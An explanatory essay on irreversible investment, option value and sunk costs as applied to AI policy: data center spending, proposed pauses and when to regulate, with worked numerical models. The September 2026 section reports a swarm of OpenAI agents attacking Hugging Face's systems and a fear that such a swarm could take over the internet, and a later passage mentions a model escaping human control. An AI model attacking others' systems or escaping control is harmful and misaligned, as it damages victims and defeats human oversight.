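# Irreversible investment, option value and sunk costs in AI policy

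## What is being decided, and the terms needed

In economics, an investment is irreversible when the investor cannot get the money back by changing course. Before investing, the investor has to decide whether it is better to wait for more information. Afterward, the investor has to decide whether the money already lost should affect the decision to continue. Public policy on artificial intelligence (AI) now raises both questions. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on *compute*, the specialized chips, data centers and power that train and run AI models. The models are improving fast, and some of the people who build them think they are improving too fast. Congress has yet to agree on rules for them.

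### Three separate choices

Public debate tends to treat three separate decisions as one. One is whether a town, a state or a national government should let companies put up data centers, and whether it should help pay for them. Americans in both parties complain of lost farmland, strained water supplies and rising electricity bills, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a strong supporter of President Donald Trump, reversed his position during a tight reelection race and urged state regulators to stop issuing new permits, according to Leubsdorf's *Trump's adamant AI stance* (2026). A bill in Congress would go further and impose a *building moratorium*, a temporary legal ban on approving, building or expanding data centers.

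Once companies have the chips, another decision is whether to slow the training of stronger models or their release to the public. A temporary stop to either is a *pause*. The toughest American proposal comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would pause advanced AI development, ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison, as Basu reported in *Washington's AI paralysis* (2026).

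Lawmakers also have to decide whether to write binding rules now, while they know little, or later, when they know more and the industry is larger. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar have worked on a fairly narrow plan that would make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. House Speaker Mike Johnson said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution", but warned against rushing into rules that Congress does not yet understand.

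Whether to build data centers, whether to limit the training of models, and whether to pass a law are separate decisions. People understandably blur them, because Trump has applied one doctrine to models and data centers alike, which Basu sums up as building faster, regulating less and beating China, and critics of the industry often oppose all of it at once. But a government could approve every data center in the country and still limit what companies train inside them, since the same chips also serve ordinary customers. A building moratorium would still let companies train the next model on existing chips. One can also want a slowdown without wanting a law. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, told the laboratories in September 2026 to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models scared them, and to stop pretending that they needed permission, according to NPR's *Trump downplays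 calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

### The terms

An *irreversible step* is a decision that nobody can undo, or that can be undone only at a large loss. Cutting down a hundred-year-old oak is an example. Irreversibility comes in degrees, and for most investments the useful question is how much the owner would lose by backing out.

*Salvage value* is what an asset would be worth if its owner sold it or put it to another use, such as the price a dealer would offer for last year's car. A *sunk cost* is the part of past spending that nobody can recover. A gym's nonrefundable joining fee is sunk once a member pays it. When an asset has salvage value, only the spending beyond that value is sunk, though people often call everything they have spent "sunk". If the car cost $30,000 and the dealer offers $22,000, only $8,000 is sunk.

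*Option value* is the gain from keeping a choice open until better information arrives. A traveler whose exam date may change buys option value when she pays extra for a refundable ticket.

The last two terms describe people who continue something they would not start today. *Rational lock-in* occurs when past steps have changed future costs and benefits so that continuing is now the better choice. For example, a couple who regret building a house but lack only the roof should probably finish it. The *sunk-cost fallacy* is continuing because of what was already spent, even though future costs and benefits favor stopping, like sitting through a dreadful film because the ticket cost $15. The two can look identical from the outside, so telling them apart requires numerical estimates of those future costs and benefits.

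Suppose a company plans a data center that will cost $100 million. Leaving aside interest and the value of waiting, the project is worth starting only if it will bring in more than $100 million. A year later the company has spent $60 million, needs another $40 million to finish, and could sell the half-built site for $15 million. Finishing now beats selling if the completed center will bring in more than $55 million, which is the $40 million still to pay plus the $15 million that the company forgoes by not selling. In symbols, with *B* for the benefit still to come, *C* for the cost still to pay and *S* for the salvage value, the company should continue when

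*B* − *C* > *S*.

Past spending does not appear in that inequality and matters only through its effect on *C* and *S*. Here it has lowered the expected income needed to justify the project from $100 million to $55 million, and the $45 million difference is the sunk part of the $60 million spent. If expected income falls to $70 million, the company would not start the project today but is right to finish it, which is rational lock-in. If expected income falls to $50 million, the company should sell. A manager who insists on finishing anyway, because otherwise the $60 million will have been wasted, commits the sunk cost fallacy.

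Before the company spends the $45 million, it has reason to be careful because it can't get the money back. Once spent, the money is gone whether the company finishes or sells, so it cannot favor either choice. Somebody can therefore say "don't build this, you will be stuck with it" in January, before the payment, and "now you had better finish it" in December, after it, without contradiction. But the amount already paid is not, by itself, a sound reason to pay the rest of the bill.

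A government has to fill in the inequality differently from a company because its *B* and *C* include effects on everyone else, such as a neighbor's electricity bill or the danger from a model that the finished data center would train. Finishing a half-built data center can therefore be well worth it for the owner but not for the surrounding county.

### How much money is at stake

*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, March 2026) put planned capital spending for the year at about $700 billion across five firms: Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Ramzanali wrote that this spending was on course to be a larger share of the American economy than the Apollo program, the interstate highways or the dot-com broadband boom at their peaks, and that only the Louisiana Purchase, and perhaps the railroads at their height, had been larger.

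That figure is already too low. By October 30, 2026, four of the five firms (all but Oracle) expected to spend $720–740 billion that year, according to Fitzgerald's tally of company forecasts in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). In January they had forecast a little over $640 billion. The new total is nearly three times what they spent two years earlier, as Chang noted in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (2026). In the third quarter they spent more than $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year before. All four are signaling higher spending in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely, barring a serious slowdown in AI.

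These totals are only a rough measure of investment in AI. They include some spending that has little to do with AI. For example, of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud-computing arm, and the rest went to other parts of the company. The totals also leave out Oracle and other builders, including Elon Musk's SpaceX, which rents data center capacity to Anthropic. The first error makes the totals too high and the second makes them too low, but neither changes the order of magnitude.

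Not all of this money is sunk, either. By the end of September the four firms had spent over $515 billion of the year's budget, which left roughly $200 billion unspent. Part of the $515 billion has salvage value, because other companies also want chips and buildings. Much of the later argument depends on how large that part is, which is a factual question.

Contracts make it even harder to count how much spending is sunk. Google reported $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of the third quarter, plus $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. Across all five firms, including Oracle, commitments for the coming years exceed $3 trillion, the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in *شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى تخصص 3 تريليونات دولار للإنفاق على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). That sum mixes near-term purchases with pledges that run for decades. If a firm can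 cancel an order for a fee of 10 percent, that 10 percent is sunk once the firm signs, but it can still decide whether to spend the other 90 percent. The reported totals are therefore a poor guide to sunk cost unless the cancellation terms are known.

The benefits are no more certain. Ramzanali cites analysts at the bank J.P. Morgan who expected $5 trillion of AI infrastructure investment over five years and estimated that the industry would need $650 billion in annual revenue to justify it. The consultants Bain & Company put the necessary revenue at $2 trillion. These estimates differ by a factor of three, so better information could be worth a lot. Meanwhile, the spending is using up the cash that used to pay for it. Fitzgerald found that the four firms' combined free cash flow (what remains from operations after capital spending) fell to about $62 billion over the latest twelve months,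 from $209 billion a year earlier.

### September 2026

The dispute over slowing AI development peaked in one weekend, after pressure had built through the summer. In July, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter asking the government to build the means to pace development, as Stanciuc recalled in *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force* (2026). That month, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In August, OpenAI said it would slow work on its newest model because of cybersecurity concerns. Early in September, an Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly warned of catastrophe.

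On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misdirected swarm might do with greater abilities. He feared that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside each company, a step Anthropic would take by itself. He then wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common limits, followed by an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments.

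Amodei also explained why he had changed his mind about timing. When others proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones of the day. He argued that current models are rich enough to learn from, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is an argument about option value, though he did not use the term, because delay is worthwhile only if something useful arrives in the meantime.

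Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Musk both endorsed the call that day (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026). Within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had backed a slower pace, by Berkowitz's count (*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Altman accepted that pacing had a downside but said it was worth it. But the investor Chamath Palihapitiya read the plea as a case for concentrating economic power in Anthropic.

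Trump answered on September 13 at his golf resort in Ireland. He said guardrails were possible, but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said he wanted to keep America's lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins". Johnson rejected a moratorium for the same reason. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) describes posts from the next day in which Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against "AI and Data Centers". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

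By the end of September, Trump's administration had in effect answered all three questions: yes to building, no to a compulsory slowdown, and not yet to binding rules. On September 29, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary safety standards, including independent audits, and he backed a rapid expansion of data centers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. These answers may not hold, since Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and AI bills could reach Trump's desk in 2027, according to Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026), though he promised before the election to become "Mr.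 Veto".

### Five positions

Five positions compete over what to do next.

- Wait before an irreversible step: a government that expects to know more soon should hold off on anything it could not take back, because the news may change the answer.
- Wait before regulating: rules written in ignorance can fix the wrong requirements in place, so lawmakers should let experience with the technology come first.
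- Treat delay as irreversible too: a lead lost to China, or a patient who dies before a cure arrives, is also beyond recovery, so waiting is no neutral default.
- Finish what has been started: where much of the work is done, the remaining cost may be small beside the remaining benefit, and stopping would throw that benefit away.
- Ignore past spending: only future costs and benefits should decide, a rule that most economics textbooks teach and that some philosophers and economists dispute.

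## The case for waiting before a step that cannot be undone

Suppose a company can build a data center for $100 million, either now or a year from now. Depending on demand, the center is equally likely to be worth $200 million or $40 million, and in a year everyone will know which. If the company builds now, it spends $100 million on a center worth $120 million on average, an expected gain of $20 million. By the usual test of whether expected value exceeds cost, it should build now.

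Now suppose it waits for the news. If the news is good, it builds and gains $100 million. If the news is bad, it builds nothing and loses nothing. At an interest rate of 10 percent, an even chance of gaining $100 million in a year is worth 0.5 × 100 / 1.1 today, or about $45 million. Building now was profitable on average, but waiting is worth more than twice as much.

The whole advantage of waiting comes from the bad case, in which the company avoids paying $100 million for a center worth $40 million. If the center were worth $80 million even with weak demand, building now would gain $40 million on average, and waiting would be only about $5 million better. A large possible loss makes waiting valuable, but a large possible gain does not, because a company that waits can still collect most of that gain next year.

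The example leaves out the revenue a center earns by opening sooner. If the extra year would bring in more than about $25 million, the company should build now. The example also assumes that construction costs stay the same, that no rival takes the customers while the company waits, and that the center has no resale value. If the company could resell it after a year for the full $100 million, building now would also be worth about $45 million, and waiting would gain nothing.

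*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives an example that includes the revenue lost by waiting. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 today, and next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50. Building now is worth $300, while waiting is worth $386, even though the firm gives up the first year's sale. If the firm could only build now or never, it should build, because $300 is better than nothing. It should also build now if the factory cost less than $642, because the lost sale would then matter more than the risk.

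### Why there must be something to learn

Economists first made this argument about land. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, asked when society should develop a place it could never restore, such as a valley that a dam would flood. Arrow and Fisher concluded in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that efficient policy would generally involve "some restriction of the activity".

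Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the argument in two periods. If society leaves the valley alone in the first period, it can choose again in the second, once it knows more. If it builds the dam, it has no second choice. Write *D* for the later benefit of a developed valley and *P* for that of a preserved one. A planner who will know both before choosing gets the better of the two every time, which is worth E[max(*D*, *P*)] on average, where E stands for the average over what might happen. A planner who will learn nothing can only pick whichever is better on average. The difference between the two is the option value:

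option value = E[max(*D*, *P*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*P*]).

The value of being able to use new information before an irreversible step can never be negative, because a planner can always ignore the information. Even a planner who doesn't mind risk and cares only about average results gains by choosing later with better information.

In the data center example, building in a year's time gains $100 million or loses $60 million, and not building gains nothing. If the company learns which outcome to expect before it decides, it builds only in the good case and gains $50 million on average. If it decides without knowing, its best choice is to build, which gains $20 million on average. The option value is the difference, $30 million in next year's money or about $27 million today. If the year brings no news, the company faces the same $20 million gamble next January. The option value is then zero,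 and the company has lost about $2 million by getting its gain a year late.

The full advantage of waiting was $25 million, which is the $27 million gained from the news minus the $2 million lost to the delay. Fisher treated the option value in environmental economics as equivalent to the one in investment theory. A later reply, *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, showed that the investment-theory version includes both the value of the news and the effect of delay.

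The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, explains that including option value in a cost-benefit analysis requires an opportunity to learn more as well as irreversibility. People who call for delay often talk only about irreversibility. A town that halts data centers for a year may gain option value if it studies its water supply during that time. It gains none if it studies nothing, though it may have other good reasons for the halt.

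A positive option value is not enough to justify waiting. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) proposes that an investor should go ahead once the cost of deferring the project exceeds the expected value of the information that waiting would bring.

### How good a project has to be

In the example, all the uncertainty ends after a year. In practice, new information keeps arriving, so a company that waited for certainty would never build anything. Investors need a rule for when to stop waiting. The standard one appears in Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty* and builds on a 1986 model by Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel.

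The firm holds a *real option*, which is the right, without the duty, to take a step later. It can pay *I* at any time and receive a project worth *V*, and *V* moves up and down at random. The firm should invest only when *V* reaches

*V*\* = β/(β − 1) × *I*,

where

β = ½ − (*r* − δ)/σ² + √{[(*r* − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2*r*/σ²}.

Here *r* is the interest rate, σ is the volatility of the project's value (the standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes), and δ is the payout rate, the share of the project's value that an investor gives up for each year of waiting. When δ is positive, β is greater than 1, so the project must be worth more than it costs to justify investing now.

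The formula for *V*\* follows from two conditions. Before investment, the option is worth *aV*^β, where *a* is a constant. At the threshold *V*\*, the option must be worth exactly what the firm gets by investing, *V*\* − *I*. The option and the payoff must also be rising at the same rate as *V* rises, or the firm could do better by investing slightly earlier or later. For each dollar that *V* rises, the payoff rises by a dollar and the option rises by β times its value divided by *V*. These rates are equal at the threshold when the option is worth *V*\*/β. So *V*\*/β = *V*\* − *I*, which rearranges to *V*\* = β*I*/(β − 1).

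If the interest and payout rates are both 4 percent and volatility is 20 percent, β is 2 and a project must be worth twice its cost to justify investing now. A data center that costs $100 million must therefore be worth $200 million, because building it also gives up the option to wait, which is worth another $100 million at that point. If the center is worth only $120 million, building now gains $20 million, but the option to wait is worth $36 million, so waiting is better. At 40 percent volatility, β falls to about 1.37 and the center must be worth about 3.7 times its cost. Pindyck considered volatility of 20 or 30 percent conservative for many projects.

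These hurdles depend heavily on the payout rate, so high hurdles don't by themselves show that the AI companies are reckless to build so much now. If a company thinks it would lose 20 percent of a project's value with each year of delay, because customers would sign with somebody else, the hurdle is only about 1.5 times the project's cost, even at 40 percent volatility. Pindyck noted that as this rate grows without limit, the choice becomes now or never and the ordinary test applies again. Whether the companies should wait therefore depends on how much they would lose to rivals, which is disputed and is discussed in a later section.

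A company may have reason to wait before building the data center even when the government has no reason to stop it. If the data center fails, the owners and lenders lose their money, and they can decide for themselves whether to take that risk. The public has its own reason to wait only when it would bear some of the irreversible loss, for example if households had to keep paying for power lines that served an empty building.

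In *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, Gries and Naudé (2022) added sudden jumps to a real options model of the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people in all areas). They concluded that the pursuit might be too expensive and slow for most private entrepreneurs.

In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), an investor's model of businesses that might adopt AI, a firm can wait, commit, or run a small trial that it can abandon. The trial beats waiting when the skills the firm gains are worth more than the trial costs. Faster progress in AI can also make a firm put off full deployment, because a system installed today may capture only part of next year's improvements. A shop might sensibly let three employees try a chatbot this year and rebuild its ordering system around one later.

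### Why society might adopt AI slowly

In these examples the worst outcome is that an investor loses money. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, asked how fast a society should adopt a technology that might prove harmful. In their model, every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that makes output grow faster. The new technology may also bring a "disaster", meaning it proves to have many harmful uses, such as disinformation or cyberattacks. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, and some of those sectors can't switch back. They give the example of schools that find chatbots harm learning but can't get rid of them.

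Nobody in the model knows at first whether a disaster is coming. Write μ for the probability that one is, given that none has happened yet, and λ for the yearly rate at which it would strike if it is coming. The belief then changes over time according to

dμ/d*t* = −λμ(1 − μ).

Each year that passes without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. Similarly, someone who has eaten a wild mushroom feels a little safer with every hour that passes without stomach pain, and gains confidence faster if bad mushrooms usually act quickly. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrated this with a 20 percent starting probability that a disaster is coming and an average wait of 20 years if it is. The probability falls to 13 percent after 10 years without a disaster and to 3 percent after 40.

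Each sector should switch when its gain from the new technology exceeds the expected loss. Let *Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ be the output of the new and old technologies, *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ their growth rates, *r* the discount rate, η the probability that a sector cannot switch back, and *d* the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output. In the case that the authors used for their numerical example, where the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should switch when

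*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > μλη × [*Q*ₒ/(*r* − *g*ₒ) + (*d* − 1)*Q*ₙ/(*r* − *g*ₙ)].

The left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, μλη is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and leaves the sector stuck. The bracket is the loss from being stuck, which is everything the old technology would have produced from then on plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output. Dividing by *r* − *g* turns a growing yearly amount into a single sum in today's money.

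Adoption is gradual because the potential damage, *d*, differs across sectors. If *d* were the same everywhere, all sectors would switch at the same time. Sectors where the damage would be low should go first, because the gain soon exceeds the expected loss. Sectors that could do great harm should wait until a disaster seems very unlikely.

The next table applies the condition using the paper's other assumptions. The discount rate is 4 percent, the old technology grows by 2 percent a year, damages are evenly distributed between one and five times output, and half the sectors would be stuck after a disaster.

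| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is coming | Sectors that should have switched if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | Sectors that should have switched if it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

Adoption speeds up late even though the belief changes less and less. Between years 30 and 40 the probability falls by only two percentage points, but this is a drop of more than a third, and the expected loss falls in the same proportion. The damage society can tolerate depends on one divided by the probability, so it rises fastest when the probability is already small.

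The last two columns show that, surprisingly, the technology that improves faster should spread more slowly after the first couple of decades. It takes almost 60 years to reach every sector, compared with a little over 40 for the technology that improves more slowly. One reason is that damage grows with capability, since AI that writes better prose also writes better propaganda. When growth rises from 2.6 to 3.8 percent, *r* − *g*ₙ shrinks from 1.4 to 0.2 percentage points, which makes permanent damage seven times as costly in today's money. The other reason is that starting a few years late hardly matters when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

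That figure of seven, however, comes from a growth rate chosen very close to the discount rate. With a discount rate of 6 percent and nothing else changed, the ranking reverses, and the faster technology should reach every sector after about 24 years and the slower one after about 31. Acemoglu and Lensman also found that the effect reverses for sectors where the damage would be smaller than the new technology's output. So faster progress justifies slower adoption only if the possible harm is large, grows with the technology and matters greatly to people who care a lot about the distant future. The model assumes these conditions, though they may well hold for AI.

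The model also assumes *lab learning*, which means that people learn about harms through time and research, even without wide use of the technology. The alternative is *learning by doing*, in which people learn about harms only by using the technology. The economist Joshua Gans has modeled AI adoption with learning by doing, where delaying adoption also delays learning. A later section examines his reply.

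Even lab learning is slow with these numbers, since one quiet year lowers the probability of a disaster only from 20 percent to about 19.2 percent. An extra year or two could therefore greatly reduce the risk, as Amodei hopes, only if learning were much faster or research made the technology itself safer. The model includes neither possibility.

### From gradual adoption to a pause

Acemoglu and Lensman used their model to derive a deployment policy. Private firms bear only part of the damage they might cause, so they adopt the technology too early. Where a government can't tax each sector according to its risks, it can let low-risk sectors use the technology freely and bar the others until a set date. On this reasoning, a bookshop could use AI now, but a power grid operator would have to wait. The model doesn't cover training runs or construction, so it supports slow deployment more directly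 than a pause in training, and it is barely relevant to a moratorium on building.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, covered development as well as deployment, and allowed for both kinds of learning. In their model, a company can scale a technology up but never back down, and it may gain more from success, or suffer less from failure, than society does. They proved that a regulator who doesn't know how the company learns can get the best worst-case result by capping how far the technology may grow in each period and revising the cap as evidence comes in. A company that knows more than the regulator may choose to go slower than the cap allows. This does no harm on balance, because it keeps open the option of stopping, which is valuable to society too. Such a cap is close to what Amodei means by pacing, and quite different from a fixed six-month halt.

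In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, argues for "building the brakes" so that governments and companies can restrain AI development if stronger evidence of danger appears. This is a real option in the strict sense, because they would gain the right to slow down without any obligation to do so. Someone who thinks a pause today would be a mistake can still want the inspectors and agreements that would make one possible next year. But Carlsmith worries that international limits would concentrate power.

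He also estimated how much a delay would have to reduce the risk from AI. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and he put the yearly risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks a reduction of that size would be quite easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades. Whether a delay is worthwhile therefore depends on how fast the risk falls during it, and his estimate of that is a judgment.

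*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how a development plan's success can depend on the productivity of safety research. Without new protections, the strongest model in Gan's scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous each month as the regulator allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. If a laboratory put all its compute into the work, and each halving took 2.9 months, that would take about 17 months. The scenario allows 30 months for development, including a year of delay before a rival might catch up. If the research were half as productive, the halvings would take about 34 months and the plan would fail. Gan took his figures from forecasters' judgments, and he notes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

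### When better information calls for less caution

An irreversible step does not always call for more caution now when better information is on the way. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) explains that the 1974 proofs of this rule covered all-or-nothing choices, or choices whose benefits rise in a straight line. Approving a single data center is close to all-or-nothing. But how fast to train stronger models and how much to spend on safety are matters of degree, and the rule can fail for such choices.

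The prospect of better information can call for less commitment now or for more. In 1980 Larry Epstein worked out a test to determine which. It considers how much a little more commitment today would change the best result people can achieve later. The answer depends on the shape of the relationship between that effect and what people come to believe.

His example of the second kind was a saver who divides her wealth among three periods and learns, before the second, what her investments will earn. Saving keeps her choices open, since she can spend the money later but can't get back what she has already spent. The prospect of this news should make her save more if she cares mostly about her total spending, but less if she strongly dislikes uneven spending. In the latter case, the news will help her use her savings better, so she can afford to spend more now.

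Ulph and Ulph's *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* added learning and irreversibility to an existing climate model and found that, for most parameter values, the prospect of better information called for smaller cuts in greenhouse gas emissions now. Economists had argued for larger cuts now, because governments would know more later and could not easily remove the gas. But cutting emissions also costs money, and a government that expects to find out how bad the damage will be can avoid paying for cuts it turns out not to need, as long as larger cuts later can make up for the slow start.

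Someone could argue the same about AI, that if researchers will know in two years how dangerous the models are, there is little reason to bear the expense of slowing down today. Narain and colleagues answer that the rule rarely fails. They showed that some conditions earlier economists had thought necessary for the rule are not, and called the remaining exceptions, including Epstein's saver, "somewhat special". That is a fair defense of the theory, but it doesn't settle the AI case, because nobody knows the shape of AI's benefits and harms.

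The strength of this objection depends mostly on whether a government could make up for a slow start. If the harm is widespread AI-written fraud, it probably could, by tightening the rules once the scale of the problem was clear, so the prospect of learning more may justify lighter rules now. If a model has escaped human control, tightening the rules two years later may not help at all. The objection is therefore strong against heavy precautions for ordinary harms but weak against precautions for the worst harms, provided those harms are likely enough to justify the precautions. Limits on AI can also do irreversible harm, as the next section explains.

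The defense by Narain and colleagues raises a further difficulty. They measured caution by how close a choice comes to the one that leaves the most freedom later, and showed that the choice leaving the most freedom is not always the smaller investment. In their example, a factory owner keeps more freedom by buying few machines if workers can easily replace them, and by buying many if workers can't. The same could be true of compute. A country without data centers keeps its farmland and money, but a country with them can still decide not to train a dangerous model and use the chips for safety research instead.

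## The case for waiting before regulating

The argument for waiting also applies to regulation. A new law makes companies spend money on lawyers, tests and redesigned products, and they can't get that money back if the law turns out to be a mistake. Lawmakers who expect to know more in a year may therefore do better to wait, for the same reason as the company with the data center.

In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) applied this reasoning to AI bills. Rinehart works at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors free markets. He thinks a widening gap between technology and the law is often a reason to wait and see where problems arise, although people often want lawmakers to catch up. Regulators hold a real option because they can act now or keep the authority to act later. On this view, a rule's benefits should exceed its costs by enough to make up for the flexibility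 that lawmakers lose by passing it.

Rinehart adds that a country without an AI statute still has many laws that cover AI. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on it, besides discrimination cases, consumer protection law and the power to recall products. A bank that uses AI to turn away borrowers because of their race is already breaking the law. When existing law can prevent more of the harm from AI, waiting to pass a new law is less risky.

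That argument is good for familiar harms but weaker for new ones, because a count of documents doesn't show what they cover, and recalls and lawsuits mostly come after the damage. For existential risks, Rinehart says detection is more important than prevention, but waiting has option value only if somebody does the detecting.

He also accepts that waiting is hard on companies, which don't know what rules they will face. He thinks this helps explain why Meta supports a federal law on children's apps, since one federal law would be easier to deal with than many state laws and court cases. Even so, he expects hasty state laws to be worse than the uncertainty.

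### When acting now is better

Suppose a rule would cost companies $60 million, none of it recoverable, and would prevent the harm from an AI product. That harm is equally likely to be $150 million or nothing, and in a year everyone will know which. Acting now prevents $75 million of harm on average, for a net gain of $15 million. A government that waits will pass the rule only if the product proves harmful, for a net gain of $90 million in that case. At an interest rate of 10 percent, an even chance of gaining $90 million in a year is worth about $41 million today, so waiting is about $26 million better.

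This assumes that no harm occurs during the year. If the product might do lasting damage before the rule takes effect, the government should subtract the expected damage from the value of waiting. Acting now is better once the expected damage exceeds about $26 million. Since the product has an even chance of being harmful, the damage in the harmful case would have to exceed about $52 million.

Doubling the later harm that the rule would prevent, from $150 million to $300 million, lowers the break-even point only from $26 million to $19 million, because a government that waits can still prevent that harm. Anyone who wants a rule now therefore has to show that serious harm could come soon, not just that it could be large. Amodei's warning about swarms of AI agents is the right kind of argument because it concerns the coming year.

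Gibson and Tang's 2025 Harvard Kennedy School paper, *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, also treats AI regulation as an investment, with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. But Gibson and Tang are more cautious than Rinehart. Because AI might do near-existential harm, they think policymakers should err on the side of caution, watch the results and be willing to reopen their decisions. Rinehart relies on the option to delay a rule, while Gibson and Tang put more weight on the options that remain after a government has passed one.

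Environmental economists have studied this conflict for decades. A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke can't recover the money if the smoke proves harmless, which is a reason to wait. But some pollution stays in the environment for a very long time and may do permanent damage, which is a reason to cut it now. Kolstad (1996) described both reasons in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*.

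Theory alone does not determine which concern should take priority. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes Kolstad's earlier result for pollution that never goes away. If none of the cleanup cost is sunk, emissions should be lower at first when learning is faster. If some of it is sunk, uncertainty could justify either higher or lower emissions.

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) shows how easily the answer can change. In Pindyck's example, a rule costs $2 billion and eliminates 300,000 tons of a pollutant's emissions a year. Each ton in the environment currently does $20 of damage a year, and in ten years that figure will change to either $10 or $30, with equal odds. An ordinary cost-benefit test favors the rule by $500 million, but waiting ten years and then deciding is $87 million better than acting now.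 Pindyck then changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Better choice | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wait | $87 million |
| The pollution fades by 1% a year instead of 2% | Act now | $162 million |
| The later damage is $0 or $40 a ton instead of $10 or $30 | Wait | $506 million |
| Repealing the rule after ten years recovers 90% of its cost | Act now | $98 million |

Widening the range of possible damage while keeping the average the same strengthens the case for waiting. Only the mild outcome can make society regret having acted early, and a wider range makes that outcome milder. It also makes the worst outcome worse, but society would want the rule in that case anyway. Pindyck called this a "good news principle". It is the reverse of the rule for investors, for whom all the value of waiting comes from the bad outcome.

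Charles Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, notes that sunk costs and political inflexibility often favor delay more strongly than permanent damage favors action. Pindyck's 1998 models give a similar result. In one example, uncertainty raised the damage needed to justify a rule from $16 to $32 per ton of pollution. Passing the rule commits society to all its future costs, while a short delay adds only a little more pollution.

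That reasoning fits AI harms that build up gradually, such as spam, much better than it fits a model's escape from human control.

### How hard AI rules are to change

The last row of the table matters most for AI policy, because the case for waiting is weaker when a mistake is cheap to undo. Suppose the government in the $60 million example could repeal its rule after a year, and companies would then save half the cost, which was for audits they no longer needed. The break-even point would fall from $26 million to about $12 million. If they could save 90 percent, it would fall to little more than $1 million. Pindyck points out that when companies think repeal is possible, they put off some of their spending, which raises the share they can save.

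Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, warn that regulation tends to be "stickier" than people expect. They give the example of SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Months after it passed the legislature, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. If the bill had become law, lawmakers would have needed to pass another one to update the threshold. Winter and Bullock would rather let an agency set such definitions, since it can revise them faster.

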